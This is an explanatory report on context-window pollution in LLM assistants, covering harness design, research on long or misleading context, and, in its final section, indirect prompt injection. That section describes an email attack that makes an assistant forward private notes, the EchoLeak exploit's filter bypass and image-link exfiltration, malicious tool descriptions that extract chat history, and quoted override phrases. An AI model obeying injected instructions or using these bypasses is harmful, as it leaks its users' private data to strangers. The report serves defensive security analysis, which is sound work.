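# Context-window pollution, and whether LLM products could keep automation separate from conversation

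## What is in a model's context window, and who puts it there?

Context pollution is text in a language model's input that makes its answer worse. A large language model (LLM) takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Its context window is the largest input it can take for one reply, though engineers often use the same term for the text that fills it. In an assistant that also works on its own, this text includes web pages, emails, program output, scheduled prompts and notes from earlier weeks, all in the same sequence as the user's words. A bad email can therefore worsen the answer to a question unrelated to email. One possible remedy is to keep automated work separate from conversation. Whether LLM products could do so depends first on how they assemble the input.

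### One sequence for every call

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM as a function from one token sequence to another. Whatever looks like memory during a conversation comes from the harness, the software around the model that assembles the input, runs the tools and stores the history. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with each request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the history briefly, so that later requests carry only the new messages, but the model can still use earlier text only if that text is in its input.

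Tirmazi and colleagues write the harness's routine as a loop. The state *I* starts as the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product) plus the tool descriptions. The harness adds the user's message to *I* and sends *I* to the model. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the response and the result to *I*, and sends all of *I* again. If it doesn't, the harness shows the response to the user and waits. One user message can trigger dozens of these passes. Every step adds to *I*, and only compaction (described below) removes anything.

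A request still has some structure when it leaves the harness. It is a list of messages, each with a role, which is a label for where the text comes from. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format on which the company trained its gpt-oss models, works through a small case about the weather. Leaving aside the system message at the front and the model's reasoning, the request is this list:

| Text in the request | Role | Who supplied it |
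| --- | --- | --- |
| "Use a friendly tone.", then a description of a weather tool | developer | whoever built the application |
| "What is the weather like in SF?" | user | the person asking |
| a call to the weather tool, with the location San Francisco | assistant | the model, on the previous pass |
| sunny: true, temperature: 20 | tool | the weather service |

Rendering software then flattens the list into a single sequence. With the special markers put into words, it runs like this:

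> *(message opens)* developer *(text begins)* Use a friendly tone. *(message ends) (message opens)* user *(text begins)* What is the weather like in SF? *(message ends) (message opens)* assistant, to weather tool *(text begins)* location: San Francisco *(call ends) (message opens)* weather tool, to assistant *(text begins)* sunny: true, temperature: 20 *(message ends) (message opens)* assistant

Each marker is one token with its own number in the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The sequence ends just after a marker opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If a developer leaves out that opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers are also a convention, and Hugging Face shows two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model that use quite different ones.

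After rendering, only a few header tokens distinguish the weather service's text from the person's. OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict (system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool). But the model learned to apply that ranking in training, and nothing in the sequence itself prevents lower-ranked text from affecting the answer.

### A role is not a signature

A message labelled "user" may not have come from the user. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows this for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Before the user's first message, the harness inserts up to four others. A developer message describes the sandbox and its permissions, and an optional second one carries instructions from a configuration file. Next come two messages in the *user* role, an optional one with instructions that Codex gathers from several sources and one that states the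 working directory and the user's shell. If the directory changes later, Codex adds another user message to record it. The person typed none of these user-role messages into the conversation. Assistant messages may not come from the model either, since Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier ones themselves.

Software also inserts reminders. Pydantic's *System Reminders* documents a component that repeats guidance during long runs, because models tend to follow their original instructions less after many tool calls. A developer might have the component add "Stay focused on the original request" to every fifth request. By default, the reminder appears at the end of that request and is left out of the next. If reminders are kept in the history instead, a run of 100 requests with a reminder every ten gains ten copies.

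Reminders go in as system prompts, with the authority of the developer's instructions, so Pydantic warns developers to include only text they wrote themselves. When a second model writes the reminder, the component sends the generated text as data under the user role, with a system note that ranks it below the user's request. Pydantic documents that this fails if the history passes through a user-interface client on its way back to the harness, because the system note drops out and the generated text then appears as plain user text. The model cannot tell from the sequence that software wrote it.

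*Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines context as the union of all information that characterises the entities relevant to an interaction. For a command-line assistant, these entities can include the user, the application, the terminal, external tools, memory modules and the model service. The definition covers only relevant entities, but a real context window holds whatever the harness put there.

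### Three emails

An assistant might check its owner's inbox every 30 minutes and also chat with her, all in one session. A session is a running history that the harness resends to the model on each call. For each check, the harness adds a scheduled prompt ("check the inbox and report anything urgent"), the model calls the mail tool, the harness appends the emails as tool output, and the model writes a one- or two-line report. This happens 48 times a day, whether or not the owner is at her desk.

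On Monday the assistant's owner mentions in the chat that her team will deploy version 2.3 of its software. At nine on Tuesday three emails come in. The first is a long industry newsletter. The second contains a false claim that the team has agreed on version 2.4. In the third, a stranger tells the assistant to forward the owner's deployment notes to an address outside the company. At eleven she asks which version to deploy.

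The newsletter is irrelevant text that only adds several thousand words between Monday's remark and Tuesday's question. It contains no false claims about the deployment and no requests.

The message about version 2.4 is false, but it is on topic and contains no instruction. A filter that removed irrelevant text would therefore miss it, as would one that looked for commands. The model now has two statements about the version in its input, one from the owner and one from an email, and has to give one of them more weight.

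The stranger's message contains an instruction, but sending an email doesn't give the stranger authority over the assistant. That authority belongs to the owner and to the companies that build and run the assistant. When a model follows instructions in text it received as data, security researchers call it prompt injection. The assistant's reply about the version may be correct even as it sends out the deployment notes, so the "answer" that pollution makes worse has to include the assistant's actions as well as its words.

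Whether a text pollutes the context window depends on what the owner asks. If the owner had asked for a digest of the newsletter, the newsletter would have been the most useful text in the window. But the harness has to select what to keep at nine, before the owner asks the question at eleven.

### Other uses of the term

Practitioners use the term "context pollution" for different things. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, uses it to mean that useful information gets buried under noisy intermediate output such as test logs and stack traces. This definition covers the newsletter but few other cases.

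Researchers have used "context pollution" more narrowly, to mean a model's overreliance on its own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asked for code for one visualisation method (UMAP) and later for another (t-SNE). With its old reply in the context, the model copied a distance setting from the first program into the second, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the old reply was left out.

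*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) turns this into an inequality. Let *U* be the user's messages so far and *A* the assistant's. The context is polluted when, on average,

*p*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *p*(correct | *U*),

that is, when the model would do better without its own past messages. The obvious cure is to delete them, and the paper also tests where that fails. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool use in which tool results sit only in the assistant's part of the history, deletion brought the success rate to 0% on every model. Sorting text by who produced it throws out the needed part with the harmful part.

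The rest of this report uses "context pollution" more broadly, for any text in the context that makes the answer worse because it is irrelevant, false, or an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. This includes false statements by the assistant itself, which may well occur in the inbox example. If the nine o'clock report reads "The team has agreed on 2.4," the false claim is then in the history twice, once in the email and once in the assistant's report. The report carries the assistant role, which OpenAI ranks above tool output. Deleting the email at that point would leave the claim in the report.

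### How the history grows and shrinks

Deleting the email would also make the conversation more expensive, because of prompt caching. The model provider stores the computation for the beginning of a context and reuses it at a lower price, as long as that beginning stays exactly the same. If the harness cut the newsletter out at noon, everything after the cut would no longer match, and the provider would have to process it again. Bolin explains that cache hits make the computation grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. Harnesses therefore tend to add new messages instead of changing old ones. This is why Codex reports a change of directory in a new message at the end and leaves the old message as it was. Anthropic similarly lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation without disturbing the cached part.

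A session's history keeps growing, so harnesses eventually have to shorten it. Compaction replaces older parts of the session with a summary, usually when the text passes some threshold, for instance 95% of the allowed length. Harnesses often keep the full transcript in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Going back to the transcript for each question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for a single question. The next compaction therefore summarises the earlier summary instead of the original history.

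Tirmazi and colleagues also gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. The test is harsh, since no prose summary holds 15,000 items well, but it shows how much compaction can lose even when the service is told what kind of question to expect. In ordinary use it isn't told, and the detail that matters most to the inbox's owner may be as small as the source of a claim. For example, shortening "An email claims that the team agreed on 2.4" to "the team agreed on 2.4" saves only a few words but removes the source.

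A subagent avoids some of this growth. It is a model call or series of calls, with its own context, that another agent starts for one task. OpenAI recommends subagents in Codex for noisy work such as exploration and log analysis, and has them return summaries instead of raw output. Vendors use the word "session" differently. In Anthropic's *Threads*, one session contains a primary thread and any number of child threads, so it can span several histories. This report would call each of those threads a session.

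### What automation and conversation can share

The inbox check and the chat run in one session, so they share the text in the window. They may also share long-term memory, which is notes that the harness stores and puts into later sessions. And they may share permissions, such as access to the same mail account and files and the ability to send and delete. "Isolation" can mean separating any of these, and separating one doesn't separate the others.

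If the harness moves the inbox check into a subagent with a fresh window, the newsletter stays out of the chat. But if the subagent can write to long-term memory, it may store a note that the team chose version 2.4. The harness may then load that note into Wednesday's conversation without the email that would show where it came from. And if the subagent has a tool for sending mail, the stranger's message could still lead it to forward the deployment notes without ever entering the conversation.

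Suppose instead that everything stays in one session and the harness lets the assistant read mail but not send it. The forwarding fails, but the false version number is still in the context window at eleven o'clock.

Tools whose output goes into the same context window can have different permissions. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex describes in its first inserted message applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects from external servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

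## How does text that contains no instructions change the answer?

The newsletter and the email about version 2.4 contain no commands, but both can make the assistant's answer at eleven o'clock worse.

These texts change the answer in different ways. The newsletter makes the input longer. If it also mentions that another company has deployed its own version 2.4, it contains a distractor, which is text that is on the question's topic but doesn't answer it. The email gives a wrong answer, which the assistant may since have repeated in a reply. In a real session these effects occur together, so researchers build artificial tasks to study each one separately.

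The problem predates autonomous assistants. In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant text makes models worse at arithmetic problems. Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input.

### Length alone

Tasks with longer inputs are usually harder in other ways too. Comparing a thousand emails takes more work than comparing ten, so a lower score on the thousand isn't evidence that length caused the drop. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which builds retrieval software for AI applications, tests the effect of length separately. Chroma hid one sentence (the "needle") in a longer text (the "haystack") and asked 18 models a question that only the needle answers. It kept the needle and the question the same while lengthening the haystack. To make sure the haystack contained no other answer, Chroma first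 searched it for the passages closest to the question and read them. It then tested eight input lengths, with the needle in eleven positions.

Performance fell as the input grew, at a rate that depended on the needle's wording. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question and measured how similar each was to the question, using cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts as represented by an embedding model. For one question, the scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. In short inputs, the better models found even the least similar needles, but as the haystack grew they lost these sooner than the others. An assistant has to find one of these less similar needles when its owner says "We're going with 2.3" on Monday and asks "Which build goes out today?" on Tuesday. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test, unlike in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

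A model could fail a question about a long text simply because it doesn't find the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still fail when they do find it. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. In one task, the model had to add three of 50 variables whose values were listed. The others were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programs. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the input, where models find it most easily. To check retrieval, they asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches.

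When essays were added as filler to extend the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses generally became smaller, but with 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy still fell by 48% on the variable sums and 7% on school mathematics.

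### Dilution and distance

Part of the effect could come from how attention works. An attention head is a component that, for each token, mixes in information from earlier tokens. It gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token scores *s* above *N* other tokens that all score the same, its weight is

exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + *N*).

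For *s* = 8, exp(*s*) is about 2,981. Among 1,000 other tokens, the relevant token gets 2,981/3,981 of the head's weight, or about 75%. Among 10,000 it gets 23%, and among 100,000 about 3%.

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. Real models have many heads in many layers, and training can partly compensate by making relevant tokens stand out more. The required change isn't very large. If the relevant token scored 12.6 above the rest instead of 8, its weight among 100,000 tokens would be back to 75%.

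Du and colleagues also have a result that dilution can't explain. They masked the filler, so that Llama and Mistral 7B, another small open model, gave it no attention weight at all. In the formula, *N* then stops growing. The models attended to exactly the same text as in the short version, only with a larger distance between the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell anyway:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
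| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues link this to a positional bias that models learn in training. But distance can't be the whole explanation either. When the researchers put the blank spaces before the evidence, leaving the evidence right next to the question, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

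Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the variable sums and 7 points on school mathematics, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics. The researchers didn't run the recitation test on these models, which sometimes refused to recite. So the evidence that length hurts even when the model can find everything comes only from two small open models.

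As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard long-document test. The method depends on the model reciting the right evidence, and it would not help with the false email, which the model might recite along with the owner's remark.

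### Text that resembles the answer

To test distractors, Chroma used the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle, the text that answers it, recommends writing every week. One distractor gives a college professor's advice instead of the classmate's, and another gives advice that the writer once thought best "but not anymore". A careful reader could rule out all four of Chroma's distractors. Chroma also chose a needle that models generally found at any input length, so that it could attribute failures to the distractors.

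A single distractor lowered the scores, and four lowered them further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and the differences grew as the input got longer. In the softmax example, a distractor that scored 7, just below the relevant token's 8, would get as much weight as about 1,100 tokens of neutral filler. One sentence about somebody else's version 2.4 could therefore do as much harm as a page or two of an unrelated newsletter.

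When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. In the inbox example, the owner can follow up if the assistant says "I can't tell which version you mean", but if it confidently tells her 2.4, she may deploy the wrong version.

All 18 models Chroma tested did better when the sentences of the haystack were shuffled, which kept the topic but destroyed the flow of ideas. This is Chroma's most surprising result, because one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation for it, but it is a reason not to treat filler as neutral padding, since most of what arrives in an inbox is coherent prose.

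In a test closer to how a real assistant is used, Chroma took 306 questions about a user's past chats and gave each model either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores, but the short version's scores were still higher. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't contain two dates that were in it.

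This experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from length, how much from distractors and how much from the extra work of searching. The short version is a best case, because people had already labelled the relevant parts. Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion that applications should select their text carefully, but it published its code so others can check the results.

### Misleading history

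Misleading history pushes a model towards a wrong answer, whereas a distractor leaves the true answer available to anyone who reads closely. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, tested the effect of misleading history on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, both compressed to run on a laptop. In one of their two tasks, an exhausted user plans to have three energy drinks before an investor pitch. The right advice is no caffeine, a 20-minute nap and cold water. In the history, however, the assistant has already excitedly agreed to one energy drink, and the user has said he'll drink several anyway. The model had to answer in the voice of a fictional character and also give its assessment in a fixed format.

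With no history, Llama scored 0.669 on a scale where 0.15 is effectively the minimum. After eight to ten turns of misleading chat, it scored 0.450. Adding a long, rambling user message and extra examples of the character's voice lowered its score to the minimum, which Gemma reached at an earlier step.

The collapse was partly a formatting failure. In 95% of the runs at the highest level, Llama failed to produce the required format, usually because it carried on in the tone of the history. When Nakatsu and Wang scored the whole text regardless of format, Llama's score fell from 0.78 to 0.38, so about half of the correct content was still there. A harness that reads only the formatted fields would still get no answer from the runs with the wrong format.

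Length probably isn't the cause, since even the longest of these prompts had only about 1,200 tokens. But the experiment combines bad advice with an insistent tone and, at the higher levels, with filler, so we can't tell how much harm each did. When Nakatsu and Wang used a separate model call to make only the assessment, Llama scored higher with the misleading chat (0.798) than without it (0.655), possibly because the chat also contained some correct advice, such as taking a nap.

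Nakatsu and Wang's proposed design keeps the history out of that separate call, so the call's input, and therefore its scores, stayed the same at every level of pollution. On short, clean prompts, the separate call improved Gemma's assessment from 0.487 to 0.695 but didn't improve Llama's. It also raised Llama's response time from about 18 to 28 seconds. Nakatsu and Wang both work for the company behind the design, and two tasks on two small models are weak evidence about large assistants. Still, if a background run leaves the claim about version 2.4 in a large assistant's session, the model may later continue from it as if the owner had accepted it.

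### The model's own earlier replies

Users rarely say everything at once. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Leading models performed roughly 39% worse than when they received the same information in one message, according to Nakatsu and Wang's summary. Laban and colleagues mainly blame premature answers. The model guesses what the user hasn't said yet, offers a solution, and then sticks to parts of it when the missing details arrive.

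This comparison both splits the task into pieces and leaves the model's early attempts in the context. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues took 103 of the mathematics problems, kept all of the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered, so the old replies account for only some of the loss.

They then compared the full history with reduced versions in 350 real conversations from public chat logs, using GPT-5 to judge the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave answers of comparable quality for three of the four models tested, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Removing all earlier replies gave comparable quality for only one model. An author checked 80 of GPT-5's quality verdicts by hand and agreed with 74.

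Old replies mattered less than one might expect, partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that didn't depend on anything earlier. But the replies sometimes did harm. Huang and colleagues classified 729 GPT-5.2 turns and found that 14.3% were polluted, a term they use only for pollution from the model's own words. In one type, which they call intent override, the model follows earlier text over the user's current request.

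In one conversation, a user asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, and three turns later asked for a test function with a different name and different inputs. With the full history, the model rebuilt the old function and never produced the new one. When a one-sentence summary replaced the old reply, the model wrote the test function. The summary recorded that the user had wanted a segmenting function but left out the code that the model would otherwise have copied.

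Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied the same question on a larger scale. They reran 2,973 conversations in the style of Laban and colleagues, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped a lot on tasks that involved calling software functions and hurt on coding tasks, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without its old replies.

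The gain came from removing the content of the old replies, not from shortening the input. On a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared once.

To remove only the harmful replies, a harness would first have to identify them. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the one-message version and neutralised one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one such change improved the result. But most changes made no difference, and about a tenth made the result worse. A reply's distance from the final question was almost unrelated to its effect, so dropping the oldest replies first wouldn't reliably remove the harmful ones. Some of the effects were noise. When the researchers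 repeated 60 of the strongest twice, only 43 came out the same way each time.

### Newer models

Two of the five models in this experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, are much newer than those Laban and colleagues tested. When the task was split across several messages, Luna's score fell by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Grok's by 0.164. The older models' scores fell more, by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. On average, the five models lost about a quarter of their one-message score. This is less than the 39% Laban and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different models.

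The effect has probably shrunk somewhat, but it hasn't gone away. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o is small. Grok scored highest of the five models on complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss, so a stronger model isn't necessarily steadier. Li and colleagues didn't test the current flagship models, and they capped replies at 1,000 tokens, which may hold back models that do best when they reason at length.

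The results on length and distractors come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In the tests by Du and colleagues, the larger models lost less performance than the small ones, which is some reason to expect today's models to lose even less. They may still lose some, especially on a day's work in a real inbox, which is more demanding than the simple tasks in these experiments.

### When more context helps

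Many of these experiments use text that isn't needed to answer the later question, such as blank spaces or haystacks that Chroma made sure didn't contain the answer. In a working session, a new message might depend on any earlier one. When Huang and colleagues deleted the entire history before each new message, the answers became clearly worse for all four models. About two thirds of the later messages in their conversations were follow-ups, such as a request to make an opening paragraph more inviting, and many follow-ups make no sense without what came before.

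Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide, turn by turn, whether GPT-5.2 should see its old replies. The resulting answers were at least as good as those with the full history in 91.6% of turns, and used 37.7% fewer tokens. The classifier wasn't very accurate at predicting when the full history would give a better answer, with an F1 score of about 0.61 out of 1. It did well overall partly because seeing the old replies often makes little difference.

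The inbox's owner can't count on that. If the harness cleared the whole session after the nine o'clock check, it would remove the newsletter and the false email by eleven, but it would also remove her remark from Monday, the only place where the right version appears. A harness that kept only her messages would handle this question well but couldn't tell her what the newsletter said.

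## What happens when injected text tells the model what to do?

The newsletter and the false version number can make the assistant's answers worse. The third email, in which a stranger tells the assistant to forward the owner's deployment notes, can make it do something she never asked for.

### From an email to an action

This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of it in 2023. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term for malicious instructions in outside content, such as an email or a web page, that enter the prompt when the application fetches that content. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions.

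At nine o'clock on Tuesday the attack would go like this:

1. The scheduled check brings the stranger's email into the session as tool output. The owner has done nothing, and the stranger needed only her address.
2. The model's developers trained it to follow instructions in ordinary language, and its input now contains one more. It should rank tool output below the owner's words, but it doesn't always do so. This time it writes a call to the mail tool, with the stranger's address and the deployment notes.
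3. The harness runs the call with the owner's permissions. The mail server accepts the message because it comes from her account, and nothing in the call shows that a stranger asked for it.

Security engineers call the last step the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Here, the assistant uses its access to the owner's mail account on behalf of the stranger, who can't log in to it.

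### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that LLMs can't reliably judge instructions by where they came from, so any agent with all three capabilities is vulnerable to data theft.

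The inbox assistant has all three in one session. Its private data includes the mailbox and anything the owner has said in the chat, such as comments about the deployment or a colleague. The stranger doesn't have to know what is there, because they can ask the model to find and share the most sensitive item.

Willison lists 14 products in which this kind of attack worked between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. Vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But users who connect their own tools can recreate the vulnerable combination of abilities without noticing. GitHub's official connector for AI agents had that combination in a single tool, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

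The trifecta lists the conditions for theft, but other kinds of damage require fewer. If the stranger had told the assistant to delete the deployment notes, the attack would have required only the email and permission to delete them.

### EchoLeak

Ways for data to leave an LLM product can be hard to recognise. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats and putting related passages into the model's context. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim Labs, a security company's research arm, used one email to get data out of Copilot.

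To reach the model, the email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft ran to catch injected instructions. The team got it through by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI. Copilot's search also had to select the email when the employee asked about something else. The team wrote a long message with sections on many common workplace topics so that one would match.

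Once the instructions were in the context, they directed the model to the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent.

Copilot could leak the data without a tool for sending mail. The model wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included the stolen data, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically. Microsoft had two protections against this. A filter removed external links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. A browser policy limited the sites from which the page could load images, but one permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data reached the attacker's server through that service. The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source.

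The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the documents Copilot had retrieved and the entire chat history. The inbox assistant could be exposed in the same way even if its harness let it read mail but not send it, because a chat window that loads images from outside addresses can also send data.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft acknowledged the flaw in a public advisory. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed to Aim that the flaw had affected no customers. An employee would hardly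 have noticed such a theft, but Microsoft was better placed to check because its service relayed the image requests.

### Tools that collect the conversation

A malicious tool can steal the conversation more directly. Normally a tool receives only the arguments that the model writes into the call, such as a city for a weather service. But the tool's publisher writes its name and description, which are also in the context.

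In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool's name and description alone could make an agent hand over its context. They trained a language model to write these names and descriptions, then tried them on 200 simulated users, each with a request, a short chat history and a set of legitimate tools. The agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the attack targeted the current request, and for 89% when it targeted the chat history. The text the agent passed on closely matched the original, scoring 0.99 for requests and 0.85 for histories on a scale where 1 means identical.

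The attack also worked on models that the researchers hadn't trained it against. With GPT-5.1 behind the agent, the rates were 71% for requests and 67% for histories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the malicious tool available alongside 19 others and chose it in 22 of 100 cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more closely. The lower rate in Claude Code doesn't fit this suggestion well, but doesn't refute it either, because the set-up was different.

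These are laboratory results. The user must first install the malicious tool, the chat histories were synthetic and only three exchanges long, and the researchers measured what the agent passed to the tool rather than what an attacker received. Still, usual precautions such as encrypting the assistant's stored notes or denying the tool access to files wouldn't help, because the model itself copies text from its context into the call. Four detectors that Jia and colleagues tried missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions, which contain no overt command.

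If the owner installed such a tool for the half-hourly inbox checks, it would be available in the same session as her chat. One call during a check could then leak Monday's conversation.

### How often injections succeed in tests

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Several use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or call tools. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the corresponding figures from Anthropic's July 2026 card. OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to generate attacks.

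| Test | Published by | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan, one attempt | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 0.5% | Claude Opus 5: 0.2% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| GPT-Red, average success rate | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |

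Both companies' models have clearly improved, but the table isn't enough to rank the companies. Anthropic's card reports a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%, so the two evaluations evidently differ. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may be better prepared for GPT-Red's attacks than for other attacks.

Repeated attempts matter because another email costs the stranger almost nothing. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability

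1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3%.

The measured 2.0% is lower, probably because attempts never succeed in some scenarios and succeed fairly easily in others. The setting also matters a lot. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

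The product around the model can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks in May on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. A developer who builds an inbox assistant on the same model may not have those safeguards.

No prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, this strong result would still be compatible with up to about 2% of all such scenarios being vulnerable. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. He wrote that before Opus 5 came out, but attackers can still change their methods once they know the defence.

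One of OpenAI's tests resembles the case of the stranger's email. An agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, which helps explain why Sol's rate was so much higher than its 3.77% against GPT-Red.

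None of these percentages is the chance that a particular user will lose data, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also notes. That chance depends on whether anyone attacks her, how good the attack is and what her assistant can do. But a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach many people. At a rate of 0.2%, if a million assistants each read one hostile email, 2,000 would carry out its instruction.

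### Attempts on the public web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month, to find out what attackers do in practice, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Many of these early matches were harmless, since articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed what remained.

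Some site owners had hidden joke instructions to change an assistant's tone, and others told assistants to recommend their business or stay away from their site. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete files on a user's computer. It judged these attacks crude and the deletion commands unlikely to work. Most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

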